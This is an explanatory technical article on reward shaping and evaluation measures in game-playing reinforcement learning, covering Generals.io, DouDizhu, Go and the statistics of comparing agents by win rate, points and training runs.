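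In Generals.io, a nonzero potential at the end of the game would reward an agent for finishing with more land and units. Suppose one agent wins 60% of its games, often by slipping past a larger army, and ends with an average potential of −0.3. Another wins 50% and ends with an average of +0.3. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first would have an average return of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and the second 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. Setting the final potential to zero removes this bias. On the last move, the agent then receives 0 minus its previous potential, which cancels the shaping reward for being ahead or the penalty for being behind.

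The potential must also be zero when a game times out. Grześ counts any state in which a time limit stops the game as a final state, even if a longer game could have continued from it. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a timeout 0, like a draw, but the agent keeps a potential of 0.6 at the timeout for being far ahead. It can wait for the timeout and collect 0.6, or launch an attack that wins the game with probability p and otherwise loses it. The attack is worth 2p − 1 on average, so attacking gives a higher expected return than waiting only if p is above 80%. With a potential of zero at the timeout, attacking is better whenever p is above 50%.

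Discounting can make this error small. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) left the potential in place at timeouts in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, a study of agents crossing a small grid. Their discount factor γ was 0.99 and their limit was 324 steps, so discounting reduced the leftover term to at most about 4% of the largest potential, whereas with γ = 1 it would not have shrunk.

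The original theorem concerns one agent that sees the full state of its environment. A Generals.io player faces an opponent that is also learning, and fog covers most of the map. These differences don't affect the sum of the shaping rewards, because the rewards cancel within every game regardless of who made the moves or what they could see. Bahrpeyma also cites a proof that potential-based shaping preserves a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. That result also depends on the final potential. Grześ describes a cooperative game with endings worth 10, 9 and −10, in which a large enough potential on the worst ending creates a new equilibrium where both agents head for it.

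### The potential that the Generals.io researchers used

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid compare the outcome reward with the same reward plus potential-based shaping. Their potential depends on how the two players' totals compare:

Φ = 0.3 × A + 0.3 × L

A = log(own army ÷ opponent's army) ÷ log 1.6

L = log(own land ÷ opponent's land) ÷ log 1.3

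A and L are limited to the range from −1 to 1, so an army 1.6 times as large as the opponent's earns the full 0.3, and a larger one earns no more. Land reaches its limit at 1.3 times the opponent's.

| Own army ÷ opponent's | Own land ÷ opponent's | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.60 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.23 |

The researchers set γ to 1 and the final potential to 0. The shaped return of a game is then

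shaped return = outcome − Φ(s₀),

and because the players start level, Φ(s₀) is zero as well. A win gives a total of +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, exactly as under the outcome reward. If a draw counts as half a win, then

win rate = (1 + average shaped return) ÷ 2.

Shaped return and win rate therefore can't rank two agents in opposite orders if both play the same opponents. This holds even over ten games, because luck affects both measures equally when they come from the same games. If some maps gave one side an early lead, Φ(s₀) would no longer be zero, but it would still be the same for every agent starting from that position.

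FightLadder's reward was designed to achieve this kind of agreement but doesn't quite do so, because the agent keeps its points for damage after the round ends. In Generals.io, the agent has to give back all the shaping reward it has gained by the time the game ends.

### A trap in the training log

The cancellation applies to the return that the agent trains on, which includes discounting. Researchers usually report the plain sum of rewards, and when γ is below 1, the payments no longer cancel in that sum. Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive what is left:

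plain sum of payments = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_T)]

The last term slightly penalizes an agent for being ahead. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at a potential of 0.3 receives 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003 per turn. Over 700 turns, a little less than the length of an average self-play game in Generals.io, the penalty adds up to 2.1. A win adds only 1, so an agent that leads throughout and wins has a logged return of −1.1. Its opponent, which is behind throughout, gains 2.1 from the same term and ends with a return of +1.1 despite losing.

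| Discount factor γ | Plain sum of payments, leader | Logged return, leader wins | Logged return, opponent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.999 | −0.21 | +0.79 | −0.79 |
| 0.997 | −0.63 | +0.37 | −0.37 |
| 0.99 | −2.10 | −1.10 | +1.10 |

In this example, the logged total becomes higher for the loser than for the winner once the lead has lasted more than 333 turns. The training objective is still sound, because the learner discounts later rewards and the log does not. If the agent takes its lead on the first move, it receives 0.297, and the later deductions, once discounted, add up to almost exactly the same amount.

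The effect reverses when the potential is negative, such as minus the distance to a goal. Shaping then rewards the agent for staying away from the goal. In three runs by Khabibullaev and Dandekar, the agent never learned to reach the goal. Games that timed out in those runs had a logged return of 2.51 to 2.77, while the few that reached the goal had 2.11 to 2.14. A researcher who looked only at the return would have concluded that the timed-out games were better.

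Setting γ to 1, as the Generals.io researchers did, avoids this problem. Logging the discounted sum does not help much, because with γ = 0.99 a win after 700 turns counts for less than a thousandth of a point. Recording the outcome separately is safer.

### Shaped runs against unshaped runs

Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained eight agents by self-play on 18-by-18 boards, four with shaping and four on the outcome reward alone. The two groups used the same four seeds and differed only in the reward. Each agent trained for 48 hours on one GPU, completing about 10,000 iterations of playing and updating the network.

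To compare the agents, the researchers saved 104 versions of them at different points in training, had every pair play 256 games, and fitted Elo ratings to the results. They couldn't have used training returns for the comparison, because in self-play the returns always average zero over the two copies.

For the first 1,500 iterations, the shaped runs were behind the unshaped runs on average. They then overtook them, and from 2,500 to 6,000 iterations each shaped run was ahead of the unshaped run with the same seed. At 5,000 and 6,000 iterations the average lead was 149 Elo points, and at 5,000 the shaped agents won 75% of their games against the unshaped agents. By 10,000 iterations the lead had fallen to 93 points and the win rate in these games to 65%.

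The leads in the four pairs behind that average were +2, −1, +152 and +219, so shaping still made a large difference for two seeds and almost none for the other two. Straka, Lisý and Schmid think the lead would have kept shrinking, but that is hard to tell from only four pairs.

The slow start may come from the easy games at the beginning of training. An untrained agent rarely captures a distant general by chance, so training started with the generals 2 to 6 cells apart and moved them farther apart in stages. An agent advanced to the next stage once it won at least 60% of its games against an opponent that played at random. When the enemy general is three cells away, capturing it immediately is usually better than building up land, so rewards for land may be a distraction. The easy stages also gave both groups of runs some of the help that shaping normally provides, so an experiment without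 them might have shown a larger benefit from shaping.

### Two strong agents, one with shaping and one without

An earlier Generals.io agent, zero v3, relied on shaping. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) first trained it to imitate moves from 16,320 games with strong human players, then improved it through self-play. Its shaping potential weighted land and army at 0.3 each and castles at 0.4.

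Without shaping, self-play soon produced an agent that did little except gather an army and attack, and experienced players could fend off these attacks. With shaping, the agent built up its position and took fewer risks. The shaped version won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one. That is a lead of about 163 Elo points, close to the 149 in the later experiment.

The difference was smaller against a third opponent, the version trained only by imitation. The shaped agent won 73.6% of its games against it, and the unshaped agent won 68.8%. Shaping may have been especially useful against reckless attacks, which were the unshaped agent's specialty.

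The later, superhuman agent used neither shaping nor human games. Over two months on the public ladder, it won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against zero v3, losing the other to a connection failure.

These results don't show that shaping would have held the agent back. The final agent had a different network from zero v3 and trained for seven days on four GPUs, while zero v3's self-play took 36 hours on one. Measuring shaping's effect at that scale would require training a second agent with the same resources and the shaped reward.

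### The same best strategy does not mean equal learning

Shaping can change how an agent plays even when it leaves the best strategy unchanged, as it did with zero v3. The theorem is about the best policy, and training usually stops well short of it. The rewards an agent receives during training affect which of many imperfect policies it ends up with.

Some simple learners keep a table that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state. Bahrpeyma explains, following a 2003 proof by Wiewiora, that shaping such a learner with the potential Φ has the same effect as starting its estimates at Φ instead of zero. Φ is then a first guess at how good each position is. A good guess saves a lot of early trial and error, and the agent relies on it less as it gains experience. The equivalence isn't exact for neural networks, but if it roughly holds, one would expect the shaped agent's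 lead to shrink.

A poor guess can also mislead the learner. Suppose both players have 150 units and one uses 45 of them to capture a castle. Its army drops to 0.7 times the opponent's, and the potential based on army and land falls by about 0.23, apart from a tiny gain for the extra cell. The castle takes 90 turns to produce 45 units. The shaping rewards cancel over the whole game, so capturing the castle doesn't reduce their total, but a learner that can't yet judge the position gets an immediate penalty. The potential for zero v3 reduced this penalty by also rewarding castles.

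Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the choice of potential matters. Their agent had to cross a grid of 9 by 9 cells to the opposite corner, passing through the only gap in a line of either wall or lava. Stepping into lava ended the attempt. The agent saw only a small area around itself, 7 by 7 cells or 5 by 5. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest open path. A third group of agents received a bonus for getting closer in a straight line, with nothing deducted for moving away, so this bonus was not potential-based. Each result below is an average over ten training runs:

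| Added reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 71% | 100% | 96% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 71% | 97% | 93% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 89% | 98% | 68% |
| Bonus without deductions | 0% | Not tested | 0% | Not tested |

None of the 20 agents with the bonus in the last row learned the task. Without the cancellation, an agent could step back and forth between two cells and collect a discounted total of about 2, roughly as much as it would have earned by reaching the goal.

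Both potentials leave the best policy essentially unchanged, but the agents trained with them were very different. In the lava task, agents usually failed because they never found the gap. The shortest path runs through the gap, so the shortest-path potential rewarded the right moves, while the straight-line potential often rewarded moves toward the lava. The difference between the straight-line potential and no shaping is small enough to be chance.

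The rule that makes the final potential zero also made deaths more common early in training. When the potential is negative, entering any final state, including death, gives a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava gave about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward gave about 0.12. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of attempts ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. An agent that dies collects the same total shaping reward as one that reaches the goal, so dying never becomes the better choice, but the agent takes time to learn this.

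The failures in the bottom right of the table are harder to explain. With the small view, three of the ten agents guided by the shortest path to the gap in the wall got stuck in loops and never learned. These were the runs in which timeouts had the higher logged return, so the reward for staying away from the goal was an obvious possible cause. Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by 1 everywhere except in the final states, which turned that reward into a penalty. Two of ten new agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

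### Why other rewards can always go wrong

Potential-based shaping changes every policy's return by the same constant, so it preserves the order of all policies as well as which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a substitute reward does not preserve the full order of all possible policies, some change of policy raises the substitute reward and lowers the true reward, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

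For agents that can toss a coin before each game and remember the result, the proof needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose the best agent wins 90% of its games and averages 10 points, and the worst wins 10% and averages 2 points. (If no single agent is best on both measures, they already disagree.) A third agent, X, wins 50% and averages 8 points. Now mix the best and the worst by letting the coin decide which of them plays:

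| Agent | Win rate | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Plays as the best agent in 50% of games | 50% | 6 |
| Plays as the best agent in 62.5% of games | 60% | 7 |
| Plays as the best agent in 75% of games | 70% | 8 |
| X | 50% | 8 |

X wins as often as the 50% mixture and scores as many points as the 75% mixture. Switching to X from any mixture between those two therefore raises the points and lowers the win rate. To avoid this, every agent would have to match the same mixture on both measures, and then the measures would rank all agents identically.

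The result also holds for an agent that can't remember the coin toss, though the proof is longer. Skalse and colleagues show that it holds even among policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given situation.

It does not hold for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, all equally important to its owner. A reward for cleaning only two of the rooms never ranks a worse result above a better one, although it sometimes scores them equally. A reward for cleaning only one room can rank a worse result higher, because it scores cleaning that room alone above cleaning the other two.

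They also claimed that for any finite list of policies, there is always a substitute reward that is neither useless nor identical to the true reward and never reverses its order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this claim. With two policies, for example, a reward that tells them apart must either agree with the true reward or reverse its order. The claim holds if the policies vary in more than one direction in how often they visit each state and take each action there.

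A shaped return can rank twenty finished agents correctly without being equivalent to win rate, so it can still be useful for choosing among them. But training adjusts an agent's probabilities by small amounts in any direction, so a reward that ranks today's agents correctly may still favor a worse one after the next update.

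## DouDizhu and Go: when points and wins are both legitimate goals

In the card game DouDizhu and the board game Go, points are part of the result. An agent that wins less often but scores more may be better for some purposes, so the choice of measure depends on whether the goal is to score points or to win. If only winning matters, a shaped return that disagrees with the win rate is misleading.

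### How bombs separate points from wins

DouDizhu, also known as Fighting the Landlord, is a Chinese card game for three players. The landlord starts with 20 cards and plays against two peasants with 17 each. The landlord wins by running out of cards first, and both peasants win if either of them does. Players take turns to beat the last combination with a higher one of the same kind, or pass. A bomb, which is four cards of the same rank, beats any ordinary combination, and the two jokers together beat everything. Playing a bomb or the pair of jokers doubles the points at stake.

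*DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) compares programs by winning percentage (WP), which is the same as win rate, and by average difference in points (ADP), which is the average number of points per game by which a program outscores its opponent. Each game is worth 1 point, doubled for every bomb played. A program that wins six games at 1 point each and loses four at 2 points each has a WP of 60% and an ADP of −0.2. Lopsided losses had the same effect in the fighting games, but in DouDizhu the size of a loss is part of the rules.

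The two measures call for different play. Suppose a player wins with probability p by holding a bomb back and with probability q by playing it. For WP, the bomb is right whenever q is larger than p. For points, the stake doubles, so the bomb is right when

2 × (2q − 1) > 2p − 1, which means q > p/2 + 1/4.

This leaves out any later bombs, but it shows the difference:

| Chance of winning without the bomb | Chance needed with the bomb, for WP | Chance needed with the bomb, for points |
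|---|---|---|
| 10% | above 10% | above 30% |
| 30% | above 30% | above 40% |
| 50% | above 50% | above 50% |
| 70% | above 70% | above 60% |
| 90% | above 90% | above 70% |

Because a bomb doubles the points at stake, a player scored on points should be more reluctant to play one when losing and more willing when winning, even if playing it somewhat lowers the probability of winning.

### DouZero's two agents

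Zha and colleagues used self-play to train one agent for each measure. The WP agent's outcome reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the ADP agent's was the points.

The agents played much as the table suggests. The WP agent used bombs aggressively, even in games it was going to lose, and did not look for extra bombs when it expected to win. The ADP agent was cautious with them. Zha and colleagues tested both agents on both measures against seven other programs. These results are averages over the two roles:

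| Opponent | WP agent: games won | ADP agent: games won | WP agent: points per game | ADP agent: points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaDou | 58.6% | 52.5% | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Imitator of human experts | 65.9% | 59.3% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| RHCP-v2 | 75.7% | 70.8% | 1.57 | 1.66 |
| RHCP | 76.4% | 72.9% | 1.59 | 1.67 |
| RLCard | 88.9% | 85.4% | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| CQN | 81.0% | 77.4% | 1.65 | 1.68 |
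| Random play | 98.9% | 98.5% | 2.73 | 3.04 |

Each agent did better on its own measure against every opponent, usually by a small amount. When the two agents played each other, the WP agent won about 56% of the games, but the ADP agent came out ahead by about 0.07 points per game, so its average win must have been at least 28% larger than its average loss. Both results are valid, since winning games and winning points are different goals.

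The main results in *DouZero* are easy to misread because they list the WP agent's winning percentage and the ADP agent's points under a single name. Against DeltaDou, a strong earlier program, they show a win rate of 58.6% and a gain of 0.258 points per game, but no single agent achieved both. The WP agent gained only 0.15 points per game, and the ADP agent won only 52.5% of its games.

### When one program wins more and another scores more

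The hand-written programs in the same tournament don't have this problem, since each used the same rules of play for both measures. Against RLCard, another hand-written program, RHCP-v2 won 69.2% of its games and RHCP won 68.2%. But RHCP gained 1.259 points per game and RHCP-v2 gained 1.121. So RHCP-v2 ranks higher by wins and RHCP by points, though the gap of one percentage point in wins may be due to chance.

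The two measures differ more in another of RHCP's pairings. Playing as the peasants against CQN, a program that learned by reinforcement learning, RHCP won 56.4% of its games but lost an average of 0.43 points per game. It must have lost many more points in a typical loss than it gained in a typical win. CQN came out ahead on points even though it had trained to win games, so a program's training goal doesn't reliably predict which measure it will do better on against a particular opponent.

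The two measures often agree. *DouZero* ranks eight DouDizhu programs by how many of the others each one beats, and the order is the same for wins and points. Either measure is also enough when one agent is far ahead. In *AI Agents for the Dhumbal Card Game* (2025), a study of a different card game, the best agent won 88.3% of rounds and gained 70.1 coins per round, while the two agents reported alongside it won 9.0% and 1.5% and lost coins.

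### AlphaDou: estimating wins and points separately

An agent can also keep track of both goals. Lei and Lei (2024), in *AlphaDou*, trained a network that makes three estimates for each possible move: the chance of winning, p, the average points if the agent wins, W, and the average points if it loses, L, which is negative. Then

expected points = p × W + (1 − p) × L.

The agent discards every move whose expected points are 5% or more below the best, then plays the remaining move with the highest chance of winning. Suppose one move has expected points of 1.00 and a 62% chance of winning, a second has 0.97 and 70%, and a third has 0.80 and 75%. The agent discards the third and plays the second. Once the stake can no longer change, the agent plays the move most likely to win, because that move also has the highest expected points.

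The 5% is a share of the best expected points, so the amount the agent can give up depends on the position. If the best move is worth 2 points, the agent can give up almost 0.1 points for a better chance of winning, but if the best move is worth only 0.1 points, it can give up almost 0.005.

Lei and Lei tried the same rule on DouZero's two agents, using the ADP agent's estimates to discard moves and the WP agent's to choose among the rest. Over 4,000 games against the ADP agent alone, this combination won 51.9% and gained 0.088 points per game, even though it sometimes passed over the move with the highest estimated points. This is possible because the estimates are imperfect. Points vary far more from game to game than wins do, so the network's estimates of them are probably noisier, and the estimated chance of winning may be a better guide for choosing between moves that look about equal.

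In another 4,000 games, this time with bidding for the role of landlord, AlphaDou won 61.7% against DouZero and gained 0.576 points per game. However, Lei and Lei describe DouZero as choosing moves by expected points, so it was not trying to win as often as possible. The WP agent might have held AlphaDou to a lower win rate.

When Lei and Lei rescored the same games to include the bids and a bonus for shutting out the other side, AlphaDou's lead grew from 0.576 to 1.585 points.

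AlphaDou may also bid on a hand it is more likely to lose than win. Players may bid up to 3 points, the highest bidder becomes the landlord, and the landlord wins or loses twice as much as each peasant. In one example, AlphaDou bids last, after a pass and a bid of 1. It estimates a 47.4% chance of winning if it bids 3, with an average gain of 9.4 points from a win and an average loss of 7.8 from a defeat. It bids 3, since by these estimates it would gain about 0.35 points on average.

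### Card-game results since 2025

The strongest recent DouDizhu results are reported in points. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) trained an agent using only the result at the end of each game. It gained 0.152 points per game against PerfectDou, the previous best agent, and 0.286 against DouZero. It overtook PerfectDou with about 40% as many training steps, even though PerfectDou's training included a hand-designed learning signal.

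Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) went further in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* by letting an agent search ahead before each move. Their agent, Ataraxos, gained 0.199 points per game against PerfectDou and 0.350 against DouZero. Neither paper gives win rates for DouDizhu, so it is unclear whether these agents also win more games than one trained purely to win.

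The same techniques produced Ataraxos, a superhuman player of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Sokota and colleagues report that it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, or 85% when a draw counts as half a win. Stratego has no stakes to double, so each game ends only in a win, a draw or a loss.

Fan and Farina also describe a "positive win rate" against Slumbot, a strong poker program, but in poker the term means money won per hand. Over a million hands, their agent gained an average of 33 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, with a margin of error of 19 thousandths. A poker player can lose a little on most hands, win a few large ones and finish ahead, so the share of hands won is a poor measure of skill. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), which tests language models at poker, also scores them by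 chips, with a correction for luck.

### Why winning Go programs give points away

At the end of a game of Go, each player gets a point for every place on the board that they occupy or surround. The player who moves second also gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points. The higher total wins, and a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by 50.

Suppose a program is 20 points ahead. One move keeps the lead and wins 98% of the time, while a safer move gives up 5 points and wins 99% of the time. A program rewarded only for winning should play the safer move. Later in the game, when every reasonable move wins, the reward is the same for a win by 15 points as for a win by 3, so the program may give up points for no benefit.

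*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo and programs modeled on it play such moves in the endgame. The moves don't lose them games, but they make the programs poor guides to the best move. Playing this way can also hurt the programs in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with an advantage. When a program's estimated chance of winning is close to zero whatever it plays, it has little basis for choosing a move that would keep the game close.

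### Training a Go program on the score

An obvious remedy is to reward the program for the final score difference. According to Pasqualini and colleagues, Go programmers commonly believed that this does not work, but nobody had published evidence. They usually argued that a single point can change the winner, which would make training unstable.

This is not a very convincing argument about instability, since the same single point changes the score only slightly but completely reverses the reward for winning. It does point to a different problem. A program that predicts scores treats the gap between winning by half a point and losing by half a point as no more important than the gap between winning by 30 points and winning by 31. It may therefore play least accurately in close games, where a one-point mistake can change the winner.

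Pasqualini and colleagues tested the belief on a small 9×9 board. They modified Leela Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaGo Zero, to predict the final score difference and search for moves that would increase it. In each training cycle, the program played 2,000 games against itself. A new network then replaced the current best only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against it, so wins decided which network was kept even though the reward was the score. Training ended after 1.4 million games, when 40 cycles in a row had brought no improvement.

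The resulting program, Leela Zero Score, played sensibly but not strongly. It lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, although it was clearly ahead in several. It tended to avoid sacrificing stones, and in balanced positions it often played to extend its lead instead of settling for a narrow win.

Some of this behavior is expected from a program rewarded for score. Suppose it can either win by 1 point for certain or attack, with a 55% chance of winning by 20 points and a 45% chance of losing by 10. The attack is worth 6.5 points on average, so a program that maximizes score should take it and lose 45% of those games. But Pasqualini and colleagues describe attacks that led to inevitable defeat, so the program was also misjudging positions.

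SAI is a similar program trained on wins and losses. After about 200,000 training games, Leela Zero Score stayed roughly 1,500 Elo points behind SAI at the same stage of training. With a gap that large, Leela Zero Score would be expected to win about one game in 5,600.

This result differs from the one in DouDizhu, where training on points lowered the agent's WP by a few percentage points but raised its score. Leela Zero Score was so much weaker than SAI that it would almost certainly have lost on total score as well, so it seems to have learned less rather than traded wins for points. The experiment is good evidence that simply swapping the reward can fail. It is weaker evidence that no program could learn from the score, because it was a single training run on a small board and used a procedure that the researchers had adapted from programs trained to win.

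### How KataGo combines winning and score

KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program, uses both. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains that it searches for moves that maximize

utility = (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) ÷ b).

Here x is the final score difference, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the score difference that the program currently expects. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent rises steeply near zero and flattens out farther away, so the score term stays between −c and c. With c at 0.4, every win is worth more than 0.6 and every loss less than −0.6.

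KataGo can still accept a slightly lower chance of winning in return for more points. Each percentage point of win probability is worth 0.02 in this formula, which gives the following exchange rates on a full-size board of 19 by 19:

| Certain gain over the expected score | Equivalent gain in win probability |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.7 percentage points |
| 5 points | 3.3 |
| 10 points | 6.2 |
| 20 points | 10.3 |
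| 50 points | 15.4 |

A gain of 50 points is worth only about 23 times as much as a gain of 1, so KataGo gains less than Leela Zero Score from gambling on a huge win. Because x₀ moves with the expected score, the curve is always steepest there, so the next point still matters when the program is 30 points ahead or behind.

Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analyzing human games and for handicap play, not to make it win more. He did not test the term on its own, so its effect on KataGo's win rate is unknown. Any reduction was small enough that KataGo still won 239 of 400 games against ELF, a leading program trained with about 50 times as much computation.

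KataGo also uses the score without changing its goal. During training, the network predicts the final score and the owner of each location on the board, as well as the winner. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership prediction for that corner will be wrong. In a two-day test, a version without these extra predictions was 190 Elo points weaker, and KataGo needed only about 60% as much training to reach the same level. The predictions give the learner some of the detailed feedback that a shaped reward provides, without rewarding the agent for anything but the result it is meant to pursue.

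### What the contest pays

For both games, the measure should match what the contest rewards. Most Go tournaments reward wins, so a program entering one should aim for wins and its designers should compare versions by win rate. In the Stratego match, Niemeijer received a fixed fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Sokota and colleagues counted the results the same way, so both sides had the same goal.

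When DouDizhu is played for stakes, players win or lose points, so ADP is the natural measure as long as it uses the actual stakes. Normally, a defeated landlord loses twice as many points as each defeated peasant would. With one weak hand, AlphaDou passes when it bids second, but Lei and Lei suggest that bidding 3 could be right if a defeated landlord lost no more than a defeated peasant. Professional JJ tournaments use this equal-loss rule, so an agent trained on the ordinary stakes could bid badly there.

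Botzone, an online platform where programs compete, scores DouDizhu in another way. Two programs play two games, swapping roles after the first. A win is worth 2 points, and each combination played adds a small bonus, such as 0.01 for a single card and 0.10 for a bomb. The bonuses are too small to outweigh a win, but they can decide the match when each program wins one game. Zha and colleagues entered the WP agent, which ranked first among 344 programs in October 2020 even though it had not trained for these bonuses.

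When a tournament adds up points over many deals but gives a prize only to the player in first place, the goal is to maximize the chance of finishing first, which neither average points nor win rate measures. For example, a player who is 5 points behind before the last deal can't catch up without a bomb, so playing one may be correct even if it lowers both the player's expected points and the chance of winning the deal.

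In teaching and analysis, where no money is at stake, the margin may be the most useful measure. A student who is far ahead in a game of Go can make a mistake that loses 5 points but barely changes the chance of winning. A program that estimates the score as well as the win probability can show the size of that mistake, which would hardly be visible from the win probability alone.

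## How many games, which opponents, how many training runs

A designer who has settled on wins or points still has to estimate them from a limited number of games, against particular opponents, with agents from a few training runs. With too few games or runs, luck alone can make two equal agents rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Against a badly chosen opponent, two agents can both win nearly 100% of their games even if one is much stronger.

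### How far off a win rate can be

If an agent's true win rate is p, its win rate over n independent games has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

In about 95% of such tests, the measured win rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. For an agent that wins about half its games, this gives:

| Games | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.8 points | ±17 points |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±10 |
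| 320 | 2.8 | ±5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | ±1 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many games.

Comparing two agents takes more games still, because both win rates are uncertain. Researchers often want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. They then need roughly

games per agent = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

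Distinguishing a 50% win rate from a 55% win rate takes about 1,560 games for each agent. If the two agents play each other and one wins 55% of the time, about 780 games in total are enough. The fighting-game styles played only ten matches per pair and the simulated drones flew only fifty races, so those tests could detect only large differences.

If an agent has won every game, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right. Straka, Lisý and Schmid use an exact method for such records. Their Generals.io agent won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, the strongest hand-written program for the game. A player with a true win rate of 79% would win 13 in a row about 5% of the time, so they report 79% as the lower bound.

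The DouDizhu programs RHCP-v2 and RHCP make a good test case because their win rates against RLCard differed by only one percentage point. RHCP-v2 won more often, but RHCP scored more points. Zha and colleagues dealt 10,000 decks and played each one twice, so each program played 20,000 games. If those games were independent, the gap in win rate has a standard error of 0.46 percentage points, and chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time.

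That result is less convincing than it sounds because both programs also played five other opponents, and with six comparisons there is about a 17% chance that at least one shows a gap this unlikely by chance alone. Their games against a program that plays at random are stronger evidence. RHCP-v2 won 96.7% of these and RHCP won 94.1%, a gap of more than ten standard errors, yet RHCP gained more points, 2.720 per game against 2.631. Zha and colleagues don't report how much points vary between games. Chance would not easily explain the difference in points if their standard deviation is below about 4.5 points per game, which seems likely but isn't certain.

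### Replaying the same deal with the seats swapped

Much of the noise in card game results comes from the cards dealt. Zha and colleagues reduce it by having two programs play each deck twice, swapping the landlord and peasant roles between games, so that a strong landlord hand helps each program once.

Suppose two equally good programs play each other, and the landlord wins 90% of the time on half the deals and 10% on the other half. In 1,000 games on separate deals, the 95% margin of error for a program's win rate is ±3.1 percentage points. If the 1,000 games instead use 500 deals, each played from both sides, the margin falls to ±1.9 points, because playing both sides cancels the advantage a deal gives to one side and leaves only the luck within each deal. Reaching that margin with separate deals would take almost 2,800 games.

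The two games on a deck are no longer independent, so the error should be computed by adding up the results for each deck and treating the deck as one observation. For the Elo ratings of their top three programs, Zha and colleagues count which program did better over both games on each of 100,000 decks, and they do this five times. Because the programs swap roles, the 0.46-point standard error above is probably too large, so the gap between RHCP-v2 and RHCP is somewhat more believable.

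Board and strategy games can use the same method. In the Generals.io tournaments, each pair of agents plays equally often from each seat. Repeating a game adds information only if something can vary, though. Two programs that always make the same move in the same position will play the same game every time.

### Games cannot replace training runs

Extra games with a finished agent do not reduce the effect of luck in training. If a researcher trains R agents and tests each in n games, the squared standard error of their average win rate is

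(variance between runs) ÷ R + (variance between games) ÷ (R × n).

Increasing n shrinks the second term towards zero and leaves the first unchanged.

Results can vary widely between training runs. Straka, Lisý and Schmid tested a way to speed up training that keeps only the quarter of each batch where results differ most from the agent's predictions. After 24 hours, the five agents trained this way had Elo ratings of 2105, 1669, 1934, 2133 and 2114. By those ratings, the best would beat the worst about 94% of the time, although the two differed only in their seed. The five agents trained on full batches had ratings from 1721 to 1796. A researcher who had trained one agent each way, using the seed that gave 1669, would have concluded that the method lowers performance, and playing more test games would not have corrected the mistake.

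The Generals.io comparison of shaped and unshaped training has the same problem. The shaped agents' final leads over the unshaped agents with the same seeds were +2, −1, +152 and +219 Elo points, an average of 93. Their standard deviation is 110, so the standard error of the average is 110 ÷ √4 = 55. With only four pairs, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so the multiplier for a 95% interval comes from Student's t distribution and rises from 1.96 to 3.18. This gives a margin of about ±175 and an interval from −82 to +268, which is compatible with shaping having a large benefit, no benefit, or doing moderate harm.

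Each of these agents had already played more than 26,000 games in the rating tournament, so extra games would barely narrow the interval. More training runs would, as long as the leads kept varying as much:

| Pairs of runs | 95% margin using 1.96 | 95% margin using the correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±125 Elo points | ±274 |
| 4 | ±108 | ±175 |
| 5 | ±97 | ±137 |
| 10 | ±68 | ±79 |
| 20 | ±48 | ±52 |

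Detecting a true lead of 93 points with 80% power would take about 13 pairs. Even if one method won all four pairs, that would be only modest evidence that it is better, because one or the other of two equally good methods would win all four an eighth of the time.

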